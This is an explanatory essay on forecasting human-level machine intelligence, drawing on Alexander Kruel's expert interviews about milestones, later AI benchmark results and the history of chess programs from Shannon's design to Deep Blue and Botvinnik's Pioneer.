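# Must intelligence be understood before it can be built? Milestones, chess and forecasts of human-level machine intelligence

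## What does the question mean, and who asked it?

Human-level machine intelligence loosely means a machine about as capable as a person across the range of mental work, such as reading a contract, planning a journey, writing software or picking up an unfamiliar job. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed since the 1950s about what building one would take. Some think engineers must first find out how the brain works, how people learn, or what intelligence is. Others think engineers can build one with computing power, data and a lot of trial and error, and explain it later. The disagreement also affects whether anyone would see such a machine coming. If building it depends on a scientific discovery, that discovery would be the warning; otherwise, observers would have to judge from what machines can already do.

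### Kruel's interviews

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu on the community blog LessWrong, began emailing researchers a list of questions about the future of AI. He asked whether they could think of "any milestone such that if it were ever reached" they would expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. A milestone here is a specified, checkable achievement by a machine, such as beating the champion at a named game. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, by the LessWrong user Gyrodiot (2020), dates the series to 2011–2013 and reproduces the covering email, in which Kruel told the researchers that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic ties and was conducting "an informal interview for a community blog".

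In the introduction to *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, Kruel wrote that he aimed to "raise and estimate" academic awareness of the risks of AI. Most of his questions dealt with danger, and milestones were a minor topic. He asked how likely badly designed AI was to cause human extinction, how fast a machine might improve itself, and whether researchers should prove an AI harmless before building it. His two aims can conflict, because an interviewer who wants to raise awareness has a motive to phrase questions in ways that someone who only wants to measure it would avoid.

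Kruel said he had no well-defined method for choosing whom to ask. He wrote to famous researchers, people he found on Wikipedia or by searching for technical terms, people who had written relevant papers, and people whom LessWrong readers suggested. He also approached companies and teams such as the makers of Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He wrote first to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, who never replied. With the first round, Kruel printed eleven anonymous replies from people who had declined to answer or did not want their answers published. One cited an employer's rules. Another considered speculation about AI a waste of time, since no existing technique seemed likely to produce anything truly human-like. Refusals like this affect the results because they leave sceptics out of the count.

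The figures that people quote from the series come from *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), a summary by AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI. It counts 37 experts and gives 2012 as a guess for when the interviews ended, a year earlier than Gyrodiot does. Kruel asked by what year the experts saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of AI roughly as good as people, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Twenty of the 37 gave all three dates, and the medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070. Each median was calculated separately, so no single respondent may have given all three. The passing of 2025 tests the forecast very little, because a 10% chance of such AI by then implies a 90% chance that it would not have arrived.

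The individual forecasts behind these medians vary widely. J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist, gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2030 in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*. Michael Littman, who works on machines that learn from reward, gave even odds by 2062 in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, and another of Kruel's respondents chose 2200. Kruel also reworded the question as he went along, so respondents answered slightly different versions, which AI Impacts pools.

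The mix of respondents probably makes the forecast dates earlier. AI Impacts sorted 27 of the interviewees by occupation (the twenty, plus seven more whose answers had enough detail for a related dataset). Ten were researchers in artificial general intelligence, the branch of the field that tries to build broadly capable machines directly. Another 13 were other AI researchers, one was a futurist, and three fitted no category. Artificial general intelligence was a small branch in 2011, but its researchers made up more than a third of the group. People who devote their careers to a goal are likely to think it is reachable, and anyone who thought it was two centuries away would have had little reason to join them.

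The answers were also not independent of each other, because Kruel published the interviews as they came in and later respondents read the earlier ones. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, said in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* that he agreed with Pat Hayes, who had appeared in the first round. Readers' comments may have discouraged some people. After reading them, one expert remarked, "I answered, they think I'm an idiot."

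A reader of the same round also objected to the wording, urging Kruel to condense four of the questions and make them less loaded. Another had proposed asking whether respondents knew certain mathematical theories of ideal AI, but conceded that the question might lead them and that researchers in a scientific survey would put it to only some respondents, to measure its effect. Kruel defended himself on LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*, writing that he had twice asked the LessWrong community to refine the questions, had changed them both times, and considered them neutral and to the point.

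There is even less evidence on the milestone question. Kruel put it only to some of his respondents, and it does not appear in the final list of questions as Gyrodiot gives it. Littman, who had run a similar survey among his colleagues at Princeton in 2001, thought that such surveys reveal more about researchers' state of mind than about the future. That seems true of the dates people predicted. The reasons they gave are more useful, because a reason can be judged on its merits whatever the sample, and several of Kruel's respondents gave reasons that bear on whether intelligence must be understood before it can be built.

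### Signals and prerequisites

People who discuss milestones often confuse signals with prerequisites. A signal is a milestone whose arrival raises the probability that human-level machine intelligence is near, whether or not it is a step on the way. A prerequisite is something needed to build such a machine. The smell of baking bread is a signal that a loaf will soon be ready, though it contributes nothing to the loaf. Flour is a prerequisite for the loaf, but it can sit in a cupboard for months before anyone bakes with it.

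Kruel was asking for a strong signal. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence within the next five years. For a milestone to raise that to 50%, the researcher must believe the milestone is nine times as likely to occur now if such a machine is less than five years away as if it is further off. Few achievements meet that standard. An impressive demonstration does not meet it if it could just as easily have come thirty years before human-level machine intelligence.

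Prerequisites follow a different rule. If no such machine can exist by a given year unless some condition has been met by then, the chance of the machine, once the condition is known to hold, equals the old chance of the machine divided by the old chance of the condition:

P(machine | condition met) = P(machine) / P(condition met)

A researcher who gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance and one of its prerequisites an 80% chance should raise the first estimate only to 12.5% when the prerequisite is met. If the researcher had given the prerequisite a 20% chance, the estimate would rise to 50%. So meeting a prerequisite is a good signal only when people had seriously doubted it would be met. Programmable computers are a prerequisite on almost any view, and engineers had them by the end of the 1940s, but their arrival did not mean that human-level machine intelligence was five years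 away.

A "no" to Kruel's question is ambiguous. A respondent may mean that nothing in particular has to happen first, or that so much has to happen that no single part of it would show that human-level machine intelligence was near. Nils Nilsson, one of the early researchers in the field, meant the second. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, he expected many technologies, with many milestones, and did not think there was a single decisive one.

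The distinction matters just as much for claims about the brain. Someone who says that a full account of how children learn would bring human-level machine intelligence close is naming a signal. The claim that nobody can build the machine until that account exists makes the account a prerequisite. This claim is much stronger, and a single machine built without the account would refute it.

### Three senses of "understanding"

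"Understanding intelligence" can mean knowing how the brain works. Neuroscientists study this by working out which cells and circuits do what when a person recognises a face or follows an argument.

Understanding intelligence can also mean knowing general principles of learning and reasoning that would hold for a brain, a computer or anything else that thinks, much as the laws of optics hold for an eye and a camera. Pei Wang, who tries to build general-purpose AI, had something like this in mind in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*. He interpreted a machine "roughly as good as humans" as one that processes information on roughly the same principles as people. He did not expect it to behave as they do or have the same abilities, because its body, experience and motives would differ.

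Understanding can also mean knowing how a finished machine produces its behaviour. Specialists call this mechanistic understanding. It means knowing the internal parts and steps behind a behaviour well enough to explain it and to predict what the machine will do next.

A builder can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. For example, to make a program that reads handwritten digits, a builder sets up a neural network, a large collection of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable connections, and shows it tens of thousands of digits with the right answers attached. After each batch, a standard procedure calculates how each connection contributed to the errors and adjusts it slightly to reduce them. After enough rounds, the program correctly reads nearly all new digits. The builder understands the learning procedure, which is general knowledge about learning, and needs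 no neuroscience to use it. But if the program misreads a particular 7 as a 1, the builder may be unable to explain why, because the answer depends on thousands of connection strengths that no person chose.

So anyone who holds that understanding must come before building has to say which kind of understanding they mean and what it is for. David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, argued in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* that designers should give robots some kind of ethical system, but would then have to understand how the robots function well enough to be sure the robots could not get around it. That is what people need to know before they can trust a machine, and they might need to know much less to build it.

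All three senses concern what people know. Whether a machine understands the words it handles is a separate dispute, and either way its builder might not know how it works.

### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system does one kind of task, while a general system does many, including some that its makers did not prepare it for. This difference, which is one of degree, explains why several of Kruel's respondents disliked his phrase "human-level". William Uther, an AI researcher, objected in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* that the phrase treats intelligence as a single quantity. He pointed out that machines already played chess better than any person, but no robot could tidy a child's bedroom. A machine can therefore be far better than people in one respect and far worse in another, and "human-level" alone does not specify which abilities count.

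The systems at the centre of today's debate did not exist when Uther wrote. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, then trained further to answer questions, reason through problems or take actions on a computer. The text comes from every subject people write about, and a single model can translate a letter, correct a program and discuss a legal case. This makes it much more general than anything Kruel's respondents had seen.

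Paul Cohen, then at the University of Arizona, told Kruel that sixty years of AI research had one fundamental lesson: "generality is hard, specialization is easy". He therefore ranked Watson, which had to handle questions on any topic, above Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People who think intelligence can be built before it is understood cite chess because machines came to beat the best players without copying how people play. People who think something essential is still missing also cite chess, since the machines that won could do nothing else and their success did not bring general intelligence.

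## Which milestones did researchers name, and what happened when machines reached them?

*Interview series on risks from AI* lists the people Kruel interviewed. At least fourteen of them answered his question about whether any milestone would lead them to expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Five named an event, and the other nine either said there was no such milestone or offered something weaker than he had asked for.

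### What the researchers answered

Pat Hayes, known for his work on giving machines common-sense knowledge, refused to name any milestones. He told Kruel that AI has none and that progress is "slow but steady". The economist Robin Hanson has argued for something similar in more detail. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he holds that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and that citation counts show the same pattern in every academic field. If AI also advances this way and nobody knows how much work remains, he sees little reason to think that the goal is five years off, since the field could as easily be only halfway there. This argument depends on not knowing how much work remains. If researchers did know, they could tell when they were close to the goal, even if progress came in small steps.

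Nils Nilsson, David Plaisted and Peter Bentley thought that too many abilities had to come together for any one of them to be decisive. Bentley wished the field were on track to build something as clever as a frog. Nilsson declined to name an event, but he said that Andrew Ng, Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Hawkins were on the right track with layered networks that model learning in the brain's cortex. Neural networks of the kind Hinton championed are the basis of today's systems.

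Others declined for different reasons. Abram Demski, then a doctoral student, pointed out that predictions about AI had mostly been wrong and saw no point in adding another. William Uther, in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, repeated his objection to the phrase "human-level" and said that a machine-learned system had probably already decided whether his readers got bank loans.

Michael Littman accepted that there would be milestones but expected them to look dull. He described human intelligence as many layers of interacting subsystems, each hard to get right and each adding little that anyone would notice. He compared the last five years before human-level machine intelligence to a person's development between 12 and 17, when the dramatic gains of early childhood are long past. If he is right, the most impressive demonstrations will come too early to warn that human-level intelligence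 is five years away.

Two people named early signs of human-level machine intelligence. Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist at Sandia National Laboratories, suggested a robot that learns from experience in a complex, unstructured environment, and thought human-level machine intelligence might then be 20 years away. Richard Carrier, a historian and philosopher, was the only one to give a set of probabilities. Once AI matched a well-trained dog, he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% within five years, 25% within ten, 50% within twenty and 90% within forty.

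The five who named an event chose very different ones:

- Hector Levesque, who works on how machines represent knowledge, chose reading comprehension at the level of a ten-year-old.
- Tim Finin, of the University of Maryland, chose a well-constructed, open-ended Turing test.
- Donald Loveland, a specialist in automated theorem proving, suggested a "pure" learning program that won at *Jeopardy!*, and put three question marks after it.
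- Leo Pape, who worked on machine learning in Switzerland, said he would be impressed if a team of robots beat professional footballers.
- Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, thought "we'll be getting close" when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw sensory input and carry its understanding from one to another.

Only Levesque and Finin answered without qualification. Neither Pape nor Legg said that a robot victory would mean human-level machine intelligence within five years. Legg may since have lost some confidence in single events as milestones. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 what a machine would have to do to count as human-level, Legg began by saying there was no one thing. But Patel was asking how to recognise human-level intelligence once it had arrived. Legg could doubt that any single test would settle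 that and still think that some tests give warning beforehand.

### What machines have done since

Of these milestones, Levesque's is the one machines have most clearly passed, although the date depends on the test. In 2017 Guokun Lai and colleagues published *RACE*, a collection of nearly 100,000 questions that English teachers in China had written for pupils aged 12 to 18. The best program at the time got 43% right, and Lai's team estimated the human ceiling at about 95%. By 2019 Google's ALBERT, an early language model, scored 89%. These pupils were learning English as a foreign language, so their exams only roughly match the reading level of a ten-year-old native speaker.

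Levesque had also proposed the Winograd schema challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to when only common sense can settle it. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase. Programs passed 90% on these questions in 2019 as well. There was less room for doubt after March 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Human-level machine intelligence had not arrived by 2024, five years after the 2019 results, and five years from GPT-4 will end in 2028.

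Paul Cohen had expected an even stronger effect from reading. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* he was "quite sure" that anything able to read and understand what it read would become vastly more generative than people within days, weeks or months. Language models have now read more than any person could, and nothing so abrupt has followed. Cohen could reply that they do not understand what they read, which would be hard to refute because his prediction included no test of understanding. Michael Dyer, who studied language understanding at UCLA, came closer to supplying one. He complained to Kruel that Watson could not read a child's story and answer questions about what the characters wanted and why they acted as they did, something current language models can do.

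Finin's milestone goes back to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to pick out the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this three-way test at the University of California San Diego and described it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their 284 participants, a mix of students and paid volunteers recruited online, played 1,023 rounds of up to five minutes each. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet slang, and interrogators chose it over the real person in 73% of its rounds. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, which had the same instructions, in 56% of its rounds, close enough to half that chance could explain the difference.

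GPT-4.5 did much worse without the instructions to play a character, winning only 36% of its rounds. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a user's statements back into questions, won 23%, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-4o won without a character to play.

Whether this meets Finin's wording depends on what "well constructed" requires. The conversations were open-ended, and the researchers had fixed their methods in advance and included ELIZA as a check on the interrogators. But five minutes leaves time for little beyond small talk. When Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet in 2002 on whether a machine would pass by 2029, they agreed that three judges would each interview every candidate for two hours. That gives a judge time to teach the candidate something new and see whether it remembers. On the generous reading, Finin's five years will end in 2030.

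Watson was not "pure" in Loveland's sense, because its engineers had combined many hand-designed methods for finding and ranking answers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, fits the word much better, since it was trained almost entirely to predict text. It answered 71% of the questions in TriviaQA, a standard quiz set, without looking anything up, and later models did better. No formal match against *Jeopardy!* champions, with buzzers and betting, seems to have taken place, so Loveland's exact event has not happened, though few people would now expect the champions to win. Counting from GPT-3, the five years ended in 2025.

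Machines reached Legg's milestone in stages, several of them at his own company, DeepMind. In 2015 DeepMind described a program that learned 49 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. By 2020 its Agent57 had beaten a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard set. But both programs learned each game separately, and Legg had asked for transfer between games. DeepMind's SIMA, from 2024, came closer. It followed written instructions in several three-dimensional games, and versions trained on all but one of the games did nearly as well on the remaining game, on average, as agents trained only on that game. The earliest defensible date for the milestone is therefore 2024, and its five years will end in 2029.

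Robots are nowhere near Pape's milestone. In June 2025, two Chinese university teams played a three-a-side match in Beijing with autonomous humanoid robots. Tsinghua University won 5–3. The robots struggled to kick the ball and stay upright, and staff carried some of them off on stretchers. RoboCup, the main international competition, aims for robots to beat the human World Cup holders by 2050.

Rohrer's weaker signal has probably appeared in a modest form. In 2022 researchers at Berkeley trained a four-legged robot to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes, both in the laboratory and outdoors. The robot learned from experience, but a park is much less complex than a household, and Rohrer did not say how complex the environment had to be. If this counts as his signal, his 20 years would run to 2042.

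In June 2011, a reader commenting on *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* chose bolder milestones than most of the experts. He gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2150. Apparently in answer to the milestone question, he named a program that could beat a chess master without having been explicitly designed for chess. On a fair reading, DeepMind's AlphaZero did this in 2017, when it learned chess, shogi and Go by a single method. He also thought that generating images of Manhattan streets realistic enough to fool people would be a huge milestone, but it seemed "impossibly distant" to him. By 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid had found that people could no longer tell computer-generated faces from photographs. Their 315 participants were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

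### How far a reached milestone should move a forecast

On the more generous readings, at least three of the five-year periods had ended by the end of 2025: Levesque's, Loveland's and the reader's. This is weak evidence against those milestones, because someone who "expects" a thing within five years may mean that it is a little more likely than not, and a single failure at those odds is not surprising.

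Suppose a forecaster gives human-level machine intelligence a 5% chance of arriving within five years. Suppose also that a certain milestone has an 80% chance of having occurred if arrival is that near, and a 20% chance if it is not. In 100 such situations, machine intelligence would arrive within five years in 5, and the milestone would have occurred in 4 of those. It would also have occurred in 19 of the other 95. The forecaster would therefore see the milestone 23 times, but human-level machine intelligence would follow within five years in only 4 of those cases, or about 17%.

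The general rule uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the milestone if arrival is near ÷ chance of it if arrival is not near)

A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by 4 gives 4 to 19, which is 17% again. Reaching 50% took a factor of nine starting from 10%, but starting from 5% the milestone has to be 19 times as likely when arrival is near as when it is not. If it still occurs in 80% of the near cases, it can occur in only about 4% of the others. That condition would be hard for a quiz show or a football match to meet. Carrier's 10% is easier to justify, because starting from 5% it implies a milestone only about twice as likely when arrival is near.

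The figures also show why Finin and Loveland could disagree about the same event. Loveland told Kruel that a machine would pass the Turing test "in its simplest form" in perhaps 20 years, but gave only even odds of full functional replacements for humans within about a century. He thought a machine was likely to pass the simple test whether or not human-level machine intelligence was near, so a pass would barely change his forecast. Finin must have thought that a pass was very unlikely unless human-level machine intelligence was near. The San Diego experiment cannot settle which of them was right, because they disagreed about what happens after a pass.

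Several milestones are much stronger evidence than one only if each adds new information. In that case, three milestones that are each four times as likely when arrival is near would multiply the odds by 64 and raise the forecaster's estimate from 5% to 77%. Large language models reached the reading comprehension, Turing test and trivia milestones within a few years of each other. But a model that reads and writes well enough to pass exams is likely to do well at trivia and conversation too, whether or not human-level machine intelligence is near. The second and third successes therefore add little, and the estimate should stay much closer to the 17% justified by one milestone than to 77%. Legg's games and Pape's footballers would add more, since they require abilities that text alone does not obviously supply.

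### Why reached milestones lose their standing

Peter Gacs, who studies the theory of computation, told Kruel that machines would far outperform people at research but that nobody would ever have to acknowledge the defeat, because people would come to regard whatever machines took over as "just not worthy of humans". Researchers use the term "AI effect" for the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as a recurring pattern in the field, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with the shortest version, that AI is whatever nobody has done yet. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that as soon as people understand a piece of AI, they dismiss it as mere computation.

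Some of this is inconsistency. Every program is computation, so discovering that a successful one is computation is no reason to think less of it. Pride may also play a part. Michael Kearns, a machine learning researcher, has suggested that people want to keep a special role for humans.

But some downgrading is fair. People choose a milestone because, in humans, the ability goes with many others. A child who can answer questions about a passage can usually also retell it, spot a contradiction in it and ignore an irrelevant sentence. A machine may have acquired the one ability without the rest. Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed this in 2017 with SQuAD, a popular reading test built from Wikipedia. They added a distracting sentence to each passage, one that would not mislead a human reader, and the average score of sixteen published programs fell from 75% to 36%. In January 2018, programs from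 Alibaba and Microsoft slightly exceeded the human score on the ordinary version of the test, but Jia and Liang's results were a good reason to discount the news.

They had learned that a high score was more likely than they had supposed even when human-level machine intelligence was far off. Under the rule above, that makes the score weaker evidence, so they were right to discount it. It is also a reason to be careful with milestones that engineers can aim at directly. Once a test becomes famous, teams build programs for it, and those programs may pass without the wider abilities the test was supposed to reveal.

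A fair correction is specific, unlike an excuse. Jia and Liang named a weakness that others could check and later programs could overcome, whereas someone who objects that "it is only statistics" has not named anything a future machine could do differently. A fair correction must also apply to both passing and failing. Someone who now says that passing a five-minute Turing test is no evidence that human-level machine intelligence is near must also accept that more than 70 years of machines failing it was no evidence that it was far away. Many people did treat that failure as evidence, and they cannot consistently discard the test only when a machine passes.

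### Two attempts to choose milestones more carefully

Kruel collected off-the-cuff answers by email. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel had earlier used a more orderly method in *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. They chose four milestones in advance: passing the Turing test, doing a third-grader's schoolwork (the level of an American eight- or nine-year-old), doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing humans altogether. They asked for dates at several levels of confidence. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040, so the San Diego result came well within the expected range.

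The 21 specialists surveyed agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other three milestones, which is close to true by definition, but they agreed on little else about the order. Some expected Nobel-quality science before a machine could pass for a person in conversation, and others expected the reverse. All of them had an interest in general AI, so the disagreement can't be explained as one between believers and sceptics. Given this disagreement, none of them has much basis for treating one milestone as a warning of another.

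Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone therefore asked how abilities depend on one another instead of when machines will acquire them. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), they proposed that experts map the abilities they think machines still lack, drawing an arrow from one ability to another wherever the first would help bring about the second. An ability with many outgoing arrows is a "canary", after the birds that miners took underground because they succumbed to bad air before people did. When machines acquire such an ability, several further advances should become easier, so observers should pay attention. One of their examples is flexible memory, the ability to store what one has learned so that one can reuse and revise it later. They recommended the method for anticipating particular harms as well as machines as broadly capable as people, and sketched a second map for the use of language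 models to manipulate voters.

A canary in this sense is a shared prerequisite. The map gives a reason for choosing one milestone over another, whereas Kruel's respondents seldom gave one, and anyone who disagrees can point to the arrow they think is wrong. But the arrows record experts' beliefs about how abilities depend on each other, and language models have already cast doubt on such beliefs once. Levesque, Finin and Loveland named three separate achievements, and engineers reached all three, or came very near, by training the same kind of network on more text.

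## How did machines master chess, and what did their builders need to know?

Machines have passed few milestones as decisively as chess, and engineers used several methods to achieve this. Some programmed in textbook knowledge of good positions, and others tried to reproduce how masters think. More recently, programs have learned the game by playing against themselves. Because the rules and the goal stayed the same, chess allows a fairly clean comparison of what each group of builders had to know.

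### Shannon's design

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described the design that most chess programs still follow. He outlined the routines a program would need but had no working program.

In principle, a machine could follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backwards to find the best move. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves a side gives about 10^120. A machine that checked a million lines a second would take more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

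The machine therefore has to stop early and estimate who stands better. For this it needs an evaluation function, a rule that gives a position a score without playing it out. Shannon offered this one as an illustration, scored from White's side:

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

Each letter is White's count minus Black's for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights, pawns, weak pawns (w) and legal moves (m). If White has an extra knight, while Black has two extra pawns and four more legal moves, the score is 3 − 2 − 0.4 = +0.6, a slight edge for White. The king counts for 200 so that no gain in material can make up for losing it. Any club player knows the piece values, but Shannon called the weights of 0.5 for weak pawns and 0.1 for legal moves his own rough estimates.

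A formula like this fails in the middle of an exchange. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, the count puts White a queen ahead for a single move. The formula is therefore useful only in quiet positions, once the captures are over.

### Minimax and the alpha-beta cut

The program combines these scores with search, looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing. The standard method, minimax, assumes that White will pick the move with the highest score and Black the reply with the lowest. Shannon illustrated it with three moves for White and three replies to each. The nine scores below are invented, but they give each of White's three moves the same result as Shannon's scores did.

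| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +1, +8 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +5 | −7 |
| C | +4, −6, +9 | −6 |

White should play A. Moves B and C could both turn out better, but only if Black blundered.

The program can reach this answer without scoring all nine positions. After finding that A guarantees +1, it finds that Black's first reply to B is worth −7. B is therefore worse than A whatever the other two replies are worth, so the program skips them. Programmers call this an alpha-beta cut. The first reply to C is worth +4, so C could still be better than A, but the second is worth −6, so the program rejects C and skips the third. It has chosen the same move after scoring six positions. It would have needed only five if it had tried Black's best reply to C first, and all nine in the worst order.

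Alpha-beta requires no knowledge of chess. It works in any game like chess where one side's gain is the other's loss, but a programmer who knows chess can make it more effective by having the program try strong moves first.

### Every move, or only the plausible ones

Shannon compared two strategies. A "type A" program examines every legal move to a fixed depth, whereas a "type B" program examines only plausible moves and follows forcing lines further. He expected type A to be slow and weak. To look three moves ahead for each side, it would have to score about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes even at an optimistic million a second. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked masters to think aloud while they chose a move, and one considered only 44 positions.

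This made type B look like the obvious choice. But Shannon wrote that the strategy should suit "the capacities and weakness of the computer" rather than copy people. He expected a computer to calculate more than a person does, while still leaving out some moves to keep the number down.

According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was more popular with programmers until the 1970s, when faster processors and better algorithms made type A stronger. Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy* credits the change to alpha-beta and its later refinements.

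In 1980 Belle, a Bell Laboratories machine with its own chess circuits, convincingly beat the selective program Chaos in a playoff. *Computer Chess and Search* describes this as perhaps the best evidence until then that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. One playoff is weak evidence, especially when one side has purpose-built hardware. The history of Cray Blitz, the 1983 world computer champion, is better evidence because its programmers changed their minds about their own program. They began with selective search but found that the time it saved often did not justify the risk of discarding a good move. When they got a faster computer, they examined every move and still kept much of the program's chess knowledge.

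### How deep a fast machine can look

Suppose a position offers about 35 legal moves, a common estimate for the middle of a game, and a computer scores 200 million positions a second for three minutes:

200,000,000 × 180 = 3.6 × 10^10 positions

Programmers measure depth in half-moves, each of which is one move by one side. Without cuts, looking d half-moves ahead means scoring 35^d positions. Since 35^6 is about 1.8 billion and 35^7 about 64 billion, the computer gets almost 7 half-moves deep. With alpha-beta cuts and perfect move ordering, the number of positions for an even depth falls to

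2 × 35^(d/2) − 1

For the small tree above, with 3 in place of 35 and d = 2, this gives the minimum of five. The number now grows roughly as the square root of 35^d, so the same three minutes take the computer about twice as far, to about 14 half-moves. (The exact formula gives a little over 13.)

These are roughly the figures for Deep Blue, which ran 480 custom chess chips on a 30-node IBM supercomputer. It typically looked 12 to 16 half-moves ahead, and 40 or more in some lines. The close match with the calculation is partly luck. Deep Blue's move ordering was imperfect and it spent some time on forcing lines, but it saved work by storing the scores of positions it had already reached.

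Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999) recalled in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. By the same arithmetic, it would search about two half-moves deeper without cuts and four deeper with ideal ones. The computer chess writers David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that each extra half-move was worth 50 to 70 rating points. At that rate, four would add 200 to 280 points, enough to score roughly 76% to 83% against the slower machine.

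### What else went into Deep Blue

Deep Blue's designers built a great deal of chess knowledge into it, although it is often described as brute force. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 parts, many of them for special kinds of position. The designers aimed to include every rule for judging positions they could find in chess books, and to add one for every known weakness in computer play. They analysed thousands of master games to decide how much each factor should count. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped to tune the program, and other grandmasters prepared its openings.

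Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. Its team then doubled the machine's speed and refined how it evaluated positions, and Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½, with two wins, three draws and one loss. Because the team had improved both speed and chess knowledge, the result does not show which mattered more.

In the first game of the rematch, a bug sent Deep Blue into a loop, and it escaped by playing a legal move at random. The move looked pointless, and Kasparov took it as a sign of superior intelligence. Deep Blue's builders could trace a fault like this because people had written the program's rules. They could not have followed an ordinary decision in full, because it involved billions of positions. Shannon had already pointed out that a designer could in principle calculate what such a machine would play, but that it would take far too long.

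Later programs relied less on speed. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 while scoring only about 8 million positions a second. At that speed, a search with ideal alpha-beta cuts would have reached a depth of about 12 half-moves in three minutes, but Deep Fritz averaged 17 or 18 in the middle of the game. Its programmers had found ways to reduce the time it spent on unpromising moves, which brought back some of type B's selectivity. Programmers had chosen these methods mainly by testing whether they won more games, with little help from the study of masters.

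### The attempt to copy human masters

De Groot found that grandmasters chose better moves to examine than strong club players did, but did not examine noticeably more moves or look much further ahead. William Chase and Herbert Simon tried to explain this in *Perception in Chess* (1973). A master, a good club player and a beginner each saw a position from a real game for five seconds, then tried to rebuild it from memory. The master placed about 16 of some 25 pieces correctly, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others.

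Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember positions as "chunks", familiar groups of pieces such as a castled king behind its pawns. They suggested that a master knows tens of thousands of chunks, and that recognising one brings plausible moves to mind. They tested only three players, but later experiments confirmed the main result, with some corrections. Masters remember even random positions slightly better than weaker players do, and in difficult positions stronger players do search more and look further ahead.

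Research on how chess masters remember positions became a basis for the psychology of expertise, and a program built on it remembered positions much as people do. But a theory of this kind of memory does not specify how to choose a good move in enough detail to build a strong program.

Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and electrical engineer, tried to supply that detail. He believed that all masters intuitively use the same few general procedures. Chess Programming Wiki's *Pioneer* dates his idea for a computer grandmaster to 1958 and the end of the project to 1990. The program, which he named Pioneer in 1977, worked out the paths by which a piece could reach a target. It then grouped each path with those of the enemy pieces that could interfere in time and the friendly pieces that could help. For instance, a king on f6 needs at least five moves to reach h1, so Pioneer could ignore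 it in an attack on h1 that would be over in four. The program aimed to win material and searched only moves that served one of these groups. This kept the search tree small and narrow but let it run deep.

Two of the project's programmers, Reznitsky and Chudakoff (1990), reported that Pioneer was too slow for tournaments but chose moves the way a highly rated player does. According to Chess Programming Wiki, they also acknowledged that a search could take several hours and that the program failed in some positions, especially endgames. Pioneer never played a complete game in public.

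In *Playing Computer Chess in the Human Style* (1993), Hans Berliner accused Botvinnik of fitting his program, Pioneer, to a few chosen examples. Botvinnik had once set 60 problems for his future program, but his 1984 book on Pioneer included only one of them, which ordinary programs of the time could have solved in seconds. In another published example, Pioneer's analysis stopped just before it would have lost a rook. Organisers of the 1989 world computer championship had offered Botvinnik a machine 100 times faster than the type he had been using and an expenses-paid trip to enter Pioneer, but he declined.

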